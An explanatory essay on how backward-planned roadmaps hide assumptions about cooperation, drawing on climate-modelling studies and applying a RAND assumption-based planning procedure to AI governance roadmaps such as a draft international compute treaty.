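# Hidden cooperation assumptions in backward-planned pathways to safe advanced AI

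## What backward planning is and how it can hide cooperation

Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that lead to it. Energy researchers developed it in the 1970s, and planners have since applied it to transport, water, cities and climate policy. Writers on AI strategy reason the same way when they describe a world that has safely come through the arrival of superintelligence and then ask what must have happened for it to get there. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The result of backcasting is usually a plan that sets out the steps from the present to a stated goal, called a roadmap or, in climate research, a "pathway".

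Plans of this kind often depend on other people behaving well. Rival governments have to reach an agreement, the parties have to keep it, and the bodies that run it have to last for decades. A cooperation assumption is a condition like these about how others will act. A planner can make several such assumptions without noticing, partly because of the habit of working backwards.

### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and backcasts

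In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) sort studies of the future by the question they answer. Forecasts answer "What will happen?" Exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", usually with a set of very different futures that an organisation can use to check its strategy. Normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?" Backcasting is in this last group, and Kishita and colleagues reserve the word for targets that present trends and ordinary planning will not reach.

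*Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) describes the Dutch part of a project by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that used both a forecast and a backcast. The forecast extended existing trends and had cars covering 75 percent more kilometres in 2030 than in 1990. The backcast started from an 80 percent cut in transport's carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and worked back to a mix of technology and behaviour that would deliver it. That mix included cars about 80 percent more fuel-efficient than those of the time, half as much driving as in the forecast, and about a quarter as much flying.

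*The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes a different kind of exploratory work, which the oil company Shell did in 1972. Shell's planners examined how much oil each exporting country had and what reason it had to pump more. No country had both ample reserves and a strong motive to produce more, so a supply squeeze was close to certain unless the importing countries acted together to cut their consumption radically. Shell lobbied governments for that joint action and failed. The planners had treated cooperation as one possible branch and wrote down what would happen without it.

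### Where the method came from and how it runs

After the 1973 oil crisis, official projections in many countries still showed energy demand climbing steeply. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins thought that future undesirable and used what Lovins called "backwards-looking analysis" to work out "soft energy paths" to a different one. The Canadian researcher John Robinson built on this work and coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed a general method for studying changes 20 to 100 years ahead. In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg gave backcasting a philosophical basis, as an approach for complex problems that the dominant trend helps cause. By 2022, Kishita and colleagues had counted 753 papers that used the word in their title, abstract or keywords.

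At its simplest a backcast has three steps. The planner fixes the endpoint, works back through milestones by asking at each one what must already be true, and then chooses actions that would bring about the earliest milestones. Robinson's version of 1990 has seven, which Geurs and van Wee summarise:

1. Determine the purpose and scope of the study.
2. Set goals, constraints and targets.
3. Describe the present system.
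4. Specify the outside variables, such as economic growth, population, fuel prices and international relationships.
5. Build the scenario.
6. Work out which behaviour, institutions and policies it requires.
7. Assess its impacts, and go back to earlier steps where the results conflict with the goals.

Ilstedt and Wangel (2013), in *Designing Sustainable Futures*, describe a typical backcast as a demanding target, one or more images of a future that meets it, and an analysis of those images. Working out how to get from the present to that future is a further use of the method. Geurs and van Wee complain that most backcasts, including Robinson's outline, pay too little attention to the timing of events between the first year and the last.

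A plan for the Danish region of Zealand shows the whole procedure on a small scale. In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) set the endpoint as an energy supply drawn entirely from local renewable sources in 2050. The region used 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would use 187 in 2050 if demand grew unchecked. They calculated that efficiency measures could cut this to 75 and that local renewable sources could yield 129. They then assigned each source to a use and outlined the transition. But they state that the region had no significant formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan, and the calculated energy balance is the same whether or not they agree to.

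### Three kinds of cooperation assumption

Some cooperation assumptions concern coordination, meaning that the parties reach an agreement or at least act together. Geurs and van Wee assumed that other OECD countries would meet the same emission targets as the Netherlands. An AI plan might assume that the United States and China agree to limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute appeals to planners because it comes mostly from specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can in principle find and count.

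Other assumptions concern compliance. Once the parties have made an agreement, the plan needs them to keep it even when they would gain by cheating. In the Dutch backcast, every resident receives a free yearly carbon budget for travel and may buy or sell permits, so the plan needs drivers and hauliers to burn no more fuel than their permits cover. The counterpart in AI is the assumption that no government that has signed a limit on compute runs a covert project, meaning an AI programme that breaches the agreement and is hidden from the other parties.

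The third kind is stable institutions, meaning that the bodies and rules the plan relies on stay in place for as long as it needs them. The Dutch permits were to replace fuel taxes and road pricing after 2015, and the allowance was to shrink in steps until 2030, so several elected governments in a row would have to keep lowering it. An AI plan may likewise need a data centre inspectorate to keep its budget, staff and legal powers long after the politicians who created it have left office.

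Defection means a failure of any of these, including refusing to join, cheating in secret and withdrawing openly. It is useful to distinguish the three because they can fail separately. For example, every party may sign a treaty and obey it for ten years before one legislature stops funding the inspectors.

### How working backwards hides them

Suppose a plan ends in 2045 with no dangerous superintelligence in existence. Working backwards, a planner might conclude that an international limit on compute must be in force in 2044, and that governments must have signed a treaty before then. Each step is an event that went well, because only such events lead to the endpoint. A planner who reasoned forwards from the start of the talks would have to consider at least three outcomes: governments sign and comply, they sign and some of them cheat, or they fail to sign. The backward planner considers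 only the first, and so leaves out the failures without meaning to and never estimates how likely they are.

The risk of failure grows with each milestone that requires cooperation. If a plan has six such milestones, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and a real plan might recover from a missed milestone. But readers who see only a list of successes have little reason to calculate the combined probability.

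Hughes contrasts backcasting with the Mont Fleur scenarios, which South African politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote together in 1992, during the transition from apartheid. The participants started from the present and debated where particular decisions would lead. Three of their four stories ended in political or economic failure. In the fourth, an inclusive settlement and cautious economic policies led to long-term growth. The group was looking for a good outcome but did not assume there would be one, and Hughes considers the bad paths as informative as the good one. The bad paths helped the participants see which decisions the good outcome depended on.

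The wording of milestones also hides assumptions about cooperation. "A treaty is signed" leaves out which governments sign and why, and the wording would be the same if the most important country had stayed away. The order of work probably encourages such wording. In Robinson's early papers, as Hughes describes them, the analyst first balances future energy supply against demand and then, in a separate step, draws out the policy implications. Many low-carbon scenarios have copied that template. The endpoint is therefore settled before anyone asks about politics, and the policies are whatever it requires. It is also hard to be specific about the distant future. Shell's planners could name the oil exporters of 1972 and guess their motives, but nobody can name the people who will run energy ministries in 2050.

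Josefin Wangel, a futures researcher at KTH in Stockholm, reviewed backcasting studies for sustainable development in 2011 to measure how common the gap was. The review covered how the studies dealt with social structures (the arrangements that shape what people do) and agency (the people and organisations that act). Wangel found that the studies set out what should change but neglected who would change it and how.

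The review is fifteen years old and covers no AI plans, so it cannot show how often AI roadmaps have the same fault. The field has also developed since then. One of the three methods that Kishita and colleagues compare includes a "what-how-who" analysis, in which planners ask what has to change for each vision, how, and who must change it. But the four guiding questions in the design framework they build from these methods begin with "when", "which", "how" and "what". The framework's list of design choices covers "who" mostly in terms of who takes part in the study. That helps when the participants are also the people who must act, but rivals whose cooperation a plan needs are less likely to be at the workshop. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) review 118 works on backcasting and on prefiguration, a tradition of activists who try to live out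 the society they want. They still urge backcasters to think harder about the agents of change and their position, and warn that some desirable futures remain wishful thinking.

A third way backward planning can hide cooperation is by treating many parties as if they were one. Backward planning suits an organisation that owns every step. NASA could reason from a Moon landing back to a rocket engine because it held the budget for both. Nobody controls all the world's power stations or AI laboratories, but a planner can write as though somebody did. Economists call this imaginary figure the social planner, who coordinates society to minimise total cost or maximise total welfare. *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (2015), a critique of optimising economic models, lists the social planner first among their shortcomings because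 "no such central coordination exists". Many integrated assessment models, the computer models behind most climate pathways, also assume a social planner.

Verbal plans can hide cooperation assumptions without using a model. Robinson assumed that analysts would apply the 1990 method to the problems of a single nation, and its fourth step lists international relationships alongside population and fuel prices, so other countries become a fixed input. But a rival port might respond when the Dutch make road freight expensive, while population growth does not. Rotterdam was the busiest port in the world when Geurs and van Wee wrote, and a neighbour that stayed out of the scheme could have hoped to win some of its traffic. The neighbour would then be free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without sharing its cost. A planner who treats the neighbour's conduct as constant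 cannot include this response in the plan.

### The defence, and the line between declared and hidden

Robinson and Dreborg both argued that backcasts should not be faulted for describing unlikely worlds. Robinson wrote that backcasting is concerned with how people can attain desirable futures, not with which futures are likely. He thought forecasters presented as objective prediction what was partly a matter of political choice. For example, a ministry that forecasts a doubling of electricity demand and builds the power stations to meet it has helped to bring the doubling about. Dreborg added that backcasting belongs to the "context of discovery", where a study is valuable for the ideas it produces, and that human intentions do not follow from causes in a way that a model can fully predict.

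Cooperation is partly a choice, and a clear picture of what it would bring may persuade people to choose it. A backcast is therefore not flawed because the future it describes is improbable. Pierre Massé, who brought this kind of thinking into French national planning in the 1960s, hoped to make desirable goals compelling enough to change present decisions.

However, this defence covers less than it may seem to. A backcast can show only that the wanted future is within reach if certain things happen. Robinson's own definition covers the endpoint's *physical* feasibility and the policies it would require. A future can meet that standard even when the parties who would have to adopt the policies have strong reasons to refuse. The result misleads only when the condition is left out and a reader takes "this future can be reached" to mean "these steps will get us there".

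An assumption is declared when the plan states it as a condition and identifies whose conduct it concerns. It is hidden when the endpoint depends on it but the plan either omits it or includes it in a milestone as though it were an ordinary event. A reader can find hidden assumptions by supposing that a condition is false and checking whether the rest of the plan still follows.

The Dutch backcast contains both declared and hidden assumptions. Geurs and van Wee state that they assume strong international cooperation, with other countries working on similar packages of measures, and they present their own package as a "what if" analysis rather than a blueprint. Readers can dispute these declared assumptions. But in listing the merits of the permit scheme, they also write that "realisation of the CO2 target is guaranteed". This is true only if the authorities catch people who drive without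 permits and no government before 2030 raises the allowance to please voters, and they mention neither condition alongside the claim. Their own account of recent history gives reason to doubt the guarantee. The official target was no growth in road traffic's carbon dioxide emissions by 2000, but emissions from Dutch transport rose by about 30 percent over the 1990s.

Declaring an assumption gives the reader something to check, though it does not make the assumption true or even plausible. Nobody can check the milestone "Training of more powerful systems stops worldwide in 2032" in advance, because it does not specify whose behaviour to examine. Written out, its assumptions might be that the American and Chinese governments both accept a limit on compute by 2032, that inspectors from each side can find any large stock of chips in the other's territory, and that both governments keep to the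 limit through at least two changes of leadership.

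## How climate pathways assume cooperation, and what happens when it is removed

Climate researchers have published hundreds of pathways to a stable climate, and most assume that all governments act together. Since 2009, several teams have rerun the models without that assumption. Comparing the results gives a rough measure of how much a backward-planned pathway can depend on cooperation.

### From a carbon budget to one carbon price

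An integrated assessment model uses assumptions about population and economic growth to project demand for energy and land. It then selects technologies and fuels to meet that demand and calculates the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, as Gambhir, Napp and colleagues (2015) explain in *Assessing the challenges of global long-term mitigation scenarios*. To get a pathway, modellers add a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide the world may still emit before its net emissions reach zero. The model then works out the steps that stay within that budget, so the calculation is a numerical form of backcasting. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes counted from 2018, which gives a slightly better than 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C.

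Many futures would stay within the budget, and the model selects the cheapest. Suppose that avoiding one more tonne of carbon dioxide costs $80 in one country and $30 in another. Avoiding that tonne in the second country instead of the first saves $50 and leaves the world's emissions unchanged. The total cost is lowest when the last tonne avoided costs the same everywhere, because no such saving remains. Economists call the cost of the last tonne the marginal cost, and the common figure is the carbon price. Some models calculate all the century's cuts at once, while others calculate them a few years at a time. In the standard set-up, both kinds give a single world price for each year.

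Bertram and colleagues treat the price as a stand-in for regulations, subsidies and any other policies that lead people to make every emissions cut that costs less than the price, so it need not be a tax. In the model, those cuts happen automatically. In reality, the same price everywhere would need all three kinds of cooperation. Every government would have to adopt equally strong policies at the same time. Each would have to make its power companies, factories and drivers obey them. And the policies would have to stay in force, and usually get stricter, through decades of elections and changes of regime. Applying one price to every region assumes all these conditions, so a modeller does not have to write them down.

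Modellers know that their pathways assume cooperation. Clarke, Edmonds and colleagues (2009), in *International climate policy architectures*, call the version in which every country takes part from the start "an idealized best-case" and keep it as a benchmark for the lowest cost at which the world could meet a target. In *Aligning differentiated mitigation capacity with the Paris agreement goals*, Brutschin, Bertram and colleagues (2025) wrote that a uniform carbon price is politically unlikely but still standard in most models. They defend it as a transparent way to find the least-cost route, not as a policy proposal. Modellers state the assumption in their technical papers, but it becomes hidden when someone copies the emissions curve into a speech or strategy document and presents it as the way to stay below 2 °C.

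### A two-region example

Suppose two regions, A and B, must together cut 30 units of emissions, with A cutting *a* units and B cutting *b*. A has already made most of its cheap cuts, so its marginal cost is 2*a*, while B's is *b*. The total cost is lowest when the marginal costs are equal, so 2*a* = *b*. Since *a* + *b* = 30, A cuts 10 units and B cuts 20, at a price of 20 per unit. Adding up the cost of each successive unit gives *a*² for A and *b*²/2 for B, or 100 + 200 = 300 in total.

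Now suppose that B's environment ministry has few inspectors and its courts rarely collect fines, so B can cut only 8 units, whatever it promises. A has to cut the other 22, and its price rises to 44.

| | One price everywhere | B can deliver only 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in A | 10 | 22 |
| Cut in B | 20 | 8 |
| Price in A | 20 | 44 |
| Price in B | 20 | 8 |
| Cost to A | 100 | 484 |
| Cost to B | 200 | 32 |
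| Total cost | 300 | 516 |

The total cost rises by 72 percent, with A's cost nearly quintupling and B's falling. Bringing B back up to 20 units would save A 384 and cost B 168, so both would be better off if A paid B any amount between those figures. But the payment achieves nothing if B's ministry cannot deliver the extra 12 units. In this example B lacks capacity, which money can build only slowly.

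The plan also requires A to accept a price of 44. If A's voters will tolerate no more than 40, A stops at 20 units, and the two regions cut 28 in total and miss the target. Modellers call a scenario "infeasible" when, as in this case, no combination of cuts meets the target within the limits they have set.

### Letting some countries start late

The Energy Modeling Forum, a model-comparison programme at Stanford University, ran the first large test of the assumption. Clarke and colleagues describe how it gave the same ten cases to ten models, some in more than one version, making 14 versions in total. The targets were concentrations of greenhouse gases in 2100, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The strictest target, 450 parts per million, roughly matched a 2 °C limit on warming.

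In half the cases, all countries began cutting emissions together in 2012. In the other half, most rich countries began in 2012, but Brazil, Russia, India and China waited until 2030. They then started at the low emissions price that the rich countries had paid in 2012 and caught up by 2050. The rest of the world joined in 2050 and caught up by 2070. Countries did nothing to prepare before they joined.

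With every country taking part, 8 of the 14 model versions could reach 450 parts per million by 2100 if concentrations could exceed that level along the way, but only 2 could when some countries started late. When concentrations could never exceed 450, 2 versions succeeded with full participation and none with late starters. The loosest target, 650 parts per million, was fairly easy to reach under either arrangement. More ambitious targets therefore depended more on cooperation, which makes sense because a loose target leaves room for some countries to do nothing for decades.

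Waiting did not always save late starters money. China's costs rose in most models and most cases, because it kept building coal-based infrastructure until 2030 and then had to cut faster. Two of the models also included a case in which the late countries agreed in advance to join on schedule, and their industries could prepare, but no cuts were required before the date. For a limit of 550 parts per million, this reduced the losses of Brazil, Russia, India and China by 31 percent in one model and 23 percent in the other. The rich countries' losses fell by about half in both. These savings depend on trust, because a power company in India will turn down a cheap coal plant only if it believes that its government will impose the carbon price on schedule.

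Some teams calculated the cost of persuading the late countries to start in 2012 by fully compensating them. For the 550 target, the rich countries would have had to pay several hundred billion dollars a year. By mid-century, these payments would match what the rich countries then spent on imported oil, about $500 billion a year at $50 a barrel.

The test was also mild in some ways. It assumed that each late group joins on schedule, that coalition members cut emissions at the lowest possible cost, and that nobody leaves. By 2070 the whole world is cooperating, as in the idealised version. The study therefore measured the cost of delayed coordination, but did not test what happens if members fail to comply or withdraw.

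A delay that affects every country can be nearly as damaging. Gambhir and colleagues ran three models with a 2 °C target, assuming the world took only moderate action until 2030. Two of them still found a solution. In one, the carbon price rose from zero to $1,400 a tonne within ten years, while emissions fell by 14 percent a year. A price of $1,000 a tonne is equivalent to adding $270 to the price of a barrel of oil. The third model met the carbon budget only after the team added an imaginary technology that removes the excess carbon dioxide at $10,000 a tonne.

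### A world of rival regions

In the next set of experiments, the modellers changed the assumed social and economic conditions for climate policy. Climate researchers use the shared socioeconomic pathways as common backgrounds for their models. These are five exploratory scenarios of how society, population and the economy might develop over this century, as Hausfather (2018) explains in *How 'Shared Socioeconomic Pathways' explore future climate change*. The third, "regional rivalry", is the least cooperative. In the summary published by IIASA (2016), an international research institute in Austria, investment in education and technology declines, economies grow slowly, and the environment is a low international priority.

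Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) reported the results for all five pathways in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*. In the regional-rivalry world, the models found no solution for the strictest climate targets, and the targets that could still be met cost more. In *SSP3*, Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues examined this world with a single model and found higher costs of cutting emissions, which is consistent with the scenario's narrative.

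These failures cannot be attributed to a lack of cooperation alone. The regional-rivalry world also has slower technical progress and fast population growth in poor countries, and either would make a strict target harder to meet even if governments worked together. Failure is also defined differently across the models. In some, it means the solver finds no solution, while in another it means a separate climate module cannot reach the target. Still, the results show that meeting strict targets depended on social and economic conditions as well as on climate policy, and a planner who tests a pathway only under favorable conditions will not discover this.

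### The runs that go missing

A model that finds no solution produces no pathway or cost estimate, so it drops out of the averages. The remaining runs come from the models with the most optimistic assumptions. Clarke and colleagues warned that this lowers the reported costs of strict targets, and Tavoni and Tol (2010) estimated the size of this effect in *Counting only the hits*.

Tavoni and Tol noticed the problem in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The report drew on 118 results for targets between 3.2 and 4.0 °C but only six for targets between 2.0 and 2.4 °C. According to its figures, tightening the target from 3.6 to 3.0 °C doubled the cost, while tightening it further to 2.2 °C added only 37.5 percent. Yet in nearly all the models, each further tightening costs more than the last. The second step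 looked cheap because the models with higher cost estimates were missing from the results for the tightest targets.

Tavoni and Tol then turned to the 2009 comparison, in which eleven model versions had reported costs. Across ten cases, these could have produced 110 results, but only 68 existed. Tavoni and Tol fitted a statistical model to those 68 and used it to estimate the missing figures. In it, the cost depended on the target, late participation, permission to exceed the target temporarily, the main technologies and the individual model. The table gives the average cost of the 450 target as a percentage of world economic output over the century.

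| Case, all at 450 parts per million | Versions that solved it, of 11 | Average cost as reported | Average with missing runs estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries start in 2012, may exceed target temporarily | 7 | 2.70 | 4.42 |
| All countries start in 2012, may never exceed target | 2 | 2.58 | 8.03 |
| Some countries start late, may exceed target temporarily | 2 | 3.62 | 8.43 |

The reported averages make the strict rule in the second row look slightly cheaper than the lenient rule in the first. Within a single cost-minimising model, the strict rule cannot be cheaper, because it only removes options. Including the missing runs made the uncertainty in the figure for late starters about fifteen times as large. The reported figure had looked precise because the two versions that solved the case happened to give similar costs.

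The corrected figures are rough, because Tavoni and Tol had to guess the cost a model would have given for a target it never met from its results for easier ones. If a target was truly impossible in some model, there was no cost to estimate. But the direction of the error is clear, and it favours the plans that need the most cooperation. A reader who is shown two pathways to 450 parts per million with late starters should also be told that the other model versions produced none.

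### Limits based on how well governments work

In delayed-participation scenarios, a country is either inside or outside the agreement. Bertram and colleagues asked how much a government could deliver once it was inside. An earlier review had found that weak institutions were by far the largest single obstacle in most published pathways to 1.5 °C, according to IIASA's *ENGAGE Summary for Policymakers*, which reports on the European research project behind both studies. Models that minimise cost put many of the emissions cuts in developing regions, where they are cheap, but many governments there struggle to enforce existing rules.

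Bertram and colleagues turned this concern into numbers that a model could use:

1. They took each country's World Bank score for "government effectiveness", which rates how well a government designs, carries out and enforces its policies.
2. They used projections of the score to 2100, which rest on expected income per person, education levels and gender equality.
3. They averaged the scores over the countries in each region of a model, counting populous countries more heavily.
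4. They sorted the scores into bands. Each band set the highest carbon price a region could impose, both in dollars and as a share of the price in the region with the highest. It also set the largest percentage by which the region could cut its emissions in a year.

The limits on yearly emissions cuts drew on how fast governments of differing quality have reduced sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that many governments have regulated. The limits loosen over the century as the projected scores for government quality improve.

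Eight modelling groups ran up to 20 scenarios with different combinations of these limits. Some scenarios also capped the use of bioenergy and the growth of technologies such as solar, wind, nuclear power and carbon capture. Others added "enablers", meaning lower energy demand, especially in rich regions, and faster electrification.

Six of the scenarios kept the budget of 1,000 billion tonnes and were used to estimate the cost of meeting it. The technology limits on their own changed carbon prices by less than a factor of two in most models. The institutional limits had a larger effect. Prices fell in the countries with the weakest governments and, in most models, rose to two or three times the uniform price in those with the strongest. With both sets of limits, prices in the countries with the strongest governments rose to three or four times the uniform price. This is the two-region example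 on a world scale, except that the two sets of limits also interact. Countries with strong governments must reach net zero earlier to make up for the others, so they need wind and solar power sooner and are affected more by the limits on how fast those can grow. When the enablers were added to both sets of limits, the price in the countries with the strongest governments was only about double the uniform price.

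The other 14 scenarios were used to find the lowest total emissions each model could achieve, and so how much warming the world could still avoid. The most ambitious pathways had about a 50 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C without institutional limits, and a 5 to 45 percent chance with them, depending on the model and the other assumptions. These percentages reflect uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. They apply only if governments follow the pathway, so the actual chance of staying below 1.6 °C is lower in every case.

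The range of 5 to 45 percent is wide because the models differ in how hard it is to make up for slow regions. Under the same institutional and technology limits, the world's emissions from 2023 onwards could be kept to between 550 and 700 billion tonnes in three models, but only to between 900 and 1,000 billion in another three. Weak institutions therefore reduce the chance of staying below 1.6 °C only a little in the most favourable models, but remove most of it in the least favourable. The evidence that institutions matter more than technology is firmer. When the researchers lifted the institutional limits but kept the technology limits, nearly all the models could again reach a better than even chance.

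The main scenarios still assume, optimistically, that governments everywhere become more effective as their people grow richer and better educated. To test this assumption, Bertram and colleagues froze every score at its 2020 level. With the technology limits and no enablers, the world emitted more than 1,000 billion tonnes before reaching net zero, and the most ambitious policy available gave only a 30 to 50 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. Even with the technology limits lifted and the enablers added, the chance of staying below 1.8 °C was no better than 40 to 55 percent. The less pessimistic results therefore depend partly on governments improving as expected.

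### Moving the effort to more capable regions

Brutschin and colleagues compared when different parts of the world reach net zero in the same scenarios. With a uniform price and the 1,000-billion-tonne budget, the rich countries of the OECD reach it around 2063 and everyone else around 2070. With the same budget and the institutional and technology limits, the OECD has to reach it around 2050 and China around 2055, while the remaining countries have until about 2075. IIASA gives a similar comparison for 2050, in which the limits lower the emissions cut required of countries outside the more capable regions from 68 percent to 44 percent.

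In the most ambitious scenario from Brutschin and colleagues, OECD emissions fall by about 85 percent between 2020 and 2040, compared with 58 percent under the uniform price. These figures are hard to compare because the ambitious scenario also has a much smaller carbon budget and lower energy demand, and only five of the eight models produced it. Most of the extra reduction may come from the tighter target. The comparison of net-zero dates is a better guide to the effect of weak institutions, although it too includes the technology limits.

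The shift makes the pathway more believable in one respect, because it no longer depends on rapid cuts by governments that cannot enforce them. It also divides the effort somewhat more fairly, according to Brutschin and colleagues. In the ambitious scenario, the OECD's share of global emissions between 2020 and 2050 falls from about 30 to about 20 percent, which is still far above what most principles of fairness would give it. But the remaining countries have to do more. Region A in the example had to pay 484 instead of 100, and a government in that position has a much stronger reason to do less than the plan requires. The redesigned pathway therefore depends more on the willingness of strong governments. It also relies on a forecast that China's government effectiveness will match the OECD's within about ten years.

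### How technology made up for some missing cooperation

The 2009 results suggested that 2 °C was almost out of reach unless every large country began cutting emissions at once. That did not happen, and global emissions grew for most of the next 15 years. Yet Bertram and colleagues found that a 2 °C pathway was still possible at what they call "manageable efforts", even with institutional limits. In the scenario with all the limits and the enablers, four of seven models had a 2030 carbon price below $100 a tonne in the regions with the strongest governments. Bertram and colleagues credit faster technical progress than earlier modellers had expected.

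They describe the earlier work as concluding that full participation from 2010 was necessary. This slightly overstates what Clarke and colleagues reported, since two model versions reached the target with some countries starting late. Still, a planner who had treated the 2009 results as fixed would have given up on 2 °C too early. How much cooperation a plan needs depends partly on what the alternatives cost. Once solar power is cheaper than coal, for example, a government may build it to save money, even without a treaty or any concern for the climate.

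Technology has not removed the need for cooperation, however. The chance of staying below 1.6 °C still falls sharply when governments are weak, and Bertram and colleagues now regard institutions as a greater obstacle than technology. Planners in 2009 also could not have relied on the technological progress that followed. Assuming it without saying so would have replaced an unstated assumption about cooperation with one about technology.

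### Governments that are able but unwilling

A score for government effectiveness measures a state's ability to carry out a policy once it has adopted it, but not its willingness to do so. Brutschin and colleagues give the examples of Australia and the United States, which have capable institutions but have had high emissions per person and have put off serious climate action, often depending on which party was in power. The models would allow each country a high carbon price and fast cuts. Brutschin and colleagues therefore treat the score as a rough guide to what a government could do and warn against using it to predict what the government will do.

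The institutional scenarios therefore relax only part of the standard pathway's assumption that every government acts and can enforce its rules. They limit what each government can enforce, but still assume that it acts up to that limit. Bertram and colleagues also note that they left out the political difficulties of a faster transition in well-governed countries, even though the limits shift work to those countries. A French or Canadian government that tried to impose three times the expected carbon price might lose the next election, and the models don't represent that possibility.

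The scores closely track income per person, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak state or a poor one. Governance can improve in the projections and stays constant in the frozen case, but it never gets worse. Each region's limits depend on its own score, so no government does less because a rival is free riding. The models also use regional averages, which can hide one country's refusal to act. None of the 20 scenarios includes a large, well-governed country that could meet its share but decides not to.

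## How to list the cooperation assumptions in an AI roadmap

Climate modellers can remove a cooperation assumption from a pathway by changing a setting and rerunning the model. Most AI roadmaps are prose, so a reader has to find the assumptions in the text.

Writers on AI governance sometimes call the story behind such a roadmap a "theory of victory", which describes a future in which the danger from advanced AI has passed and explains how the world got there. A list of milestones is not a full theory of victory if it doesn't explain why each government, company or agency would do its part. Listing the cooperation assumptions shows where an explanation is missing.

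### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. In the late 1980s, Army planners were trying to look 30 years ahead by extending existing trends, and then the Soviet empire collapsed. With RAND's method, planners instead start from an existing plan and identify the assumptions it depends on.

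They define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies a plan. The definition deliberately covers both true and false assertions. They count "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, even though it looks like a fact, because somebody estimated the number from indirect evidence. A figure for the number of AI chips in China would count for the same reason.

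The earlier *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should the assumption prove false. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which is clearer. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily to prepare for it. But its doctrine would have stayed the same if it had fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The doctrine did depend on American long-range weapons being effective.

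An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Planners have to set this period first, because almost any assumption will fail eventually. The rest of RAND's method deals with what to do about assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

When Dewar and colleagues applied the method to the Army's draft doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were stated in the documents and eight were implicit. Among the examples they print, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. This is one case, judged by the method's inventors, but it suggests that it is worth looking for assumptions beyond those a plan lists.

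The evidence that the method prevents failures is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. They also warn that it is less useful for tentative plans and for plans that ignore limits on resources, because these seldom reveal the planners' trade-offs. Many AI roadmaps are tentative, so a reader may have to supply details before there is anything to test.

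### The procedure

RAND's method covers every kind of belief about the future. Cooperation assumptions need extra questions because they fail when another party decides to do something else.

1. Rewrite each milestone as a sentence that names who acts.
2. Record what that party must do, what it gives up, for how long, and who would notice if it stopped.
3. Mark the assumption as argued for or stipulated. It is argued for only if the planner explains why this party would act this way. An explanation of why the world would benefit is not enough, and a question that the planner leaves open counts as stipulated.
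4. Suppose that the party does the opposite. If the plan then needs a major change, the assumption is load-bearing.
5. Name a plausible event that would make the assumption fail within the plan's lifetime. If there is one, the assumption is vulnerable.

The milestone "AI chips come under international monitoring", for example, is part of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to rewrite the milestone as actions by particular governments. The American and Chinese governments must each find every large cluster of AI chips on their territory and move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which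 would have cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025.

For as long as the treaty lasts, potentially decades, each government gives up the secrecy of its chip holdings and forgoes a reserve that it could use if the treaty collapsed. Inspectors, whistleblowers or the other side's intelligence services might notice if a government failed to comply. The assumption of compliance is load-bearing, because a hidden stock of chips could be enough to train the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent. It is also vulnerable, since an army might keep one cluster off the register.

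Scher and colleagues argue mostly for one half of this assumption, that cheating would be hard to hide because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But a government that expects to be caught has a reason to comply only if it also minds the consequences, and that depends on what it stands to gain.

Implicit assumptions are harder to find. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that express a choice, such as "we will stress offensive operations", and asking what must be true for that choice to be right. A promise to have the best soldiers reveals much less because it expresses no real choice. They also advise noting each place where the plan depends on a condition and checking whether the plan covers what to do if that condition fails.

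Planning can add assumptions. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories and so comes to depend on stable interest rates, which it had no reason to consider before. Similarly, a ban on large training runs makes a secret run more valuable, so a planner who proposes the ban has to add an assumption about covert projects. Dewar also suggests showing the finished list to outsiders and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. For an AI treaty, the most useful outsider might be someone who knows how the Chinese government makes decisions.

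### A draft treaty that argues for its assumptions

The treaty would ban new AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

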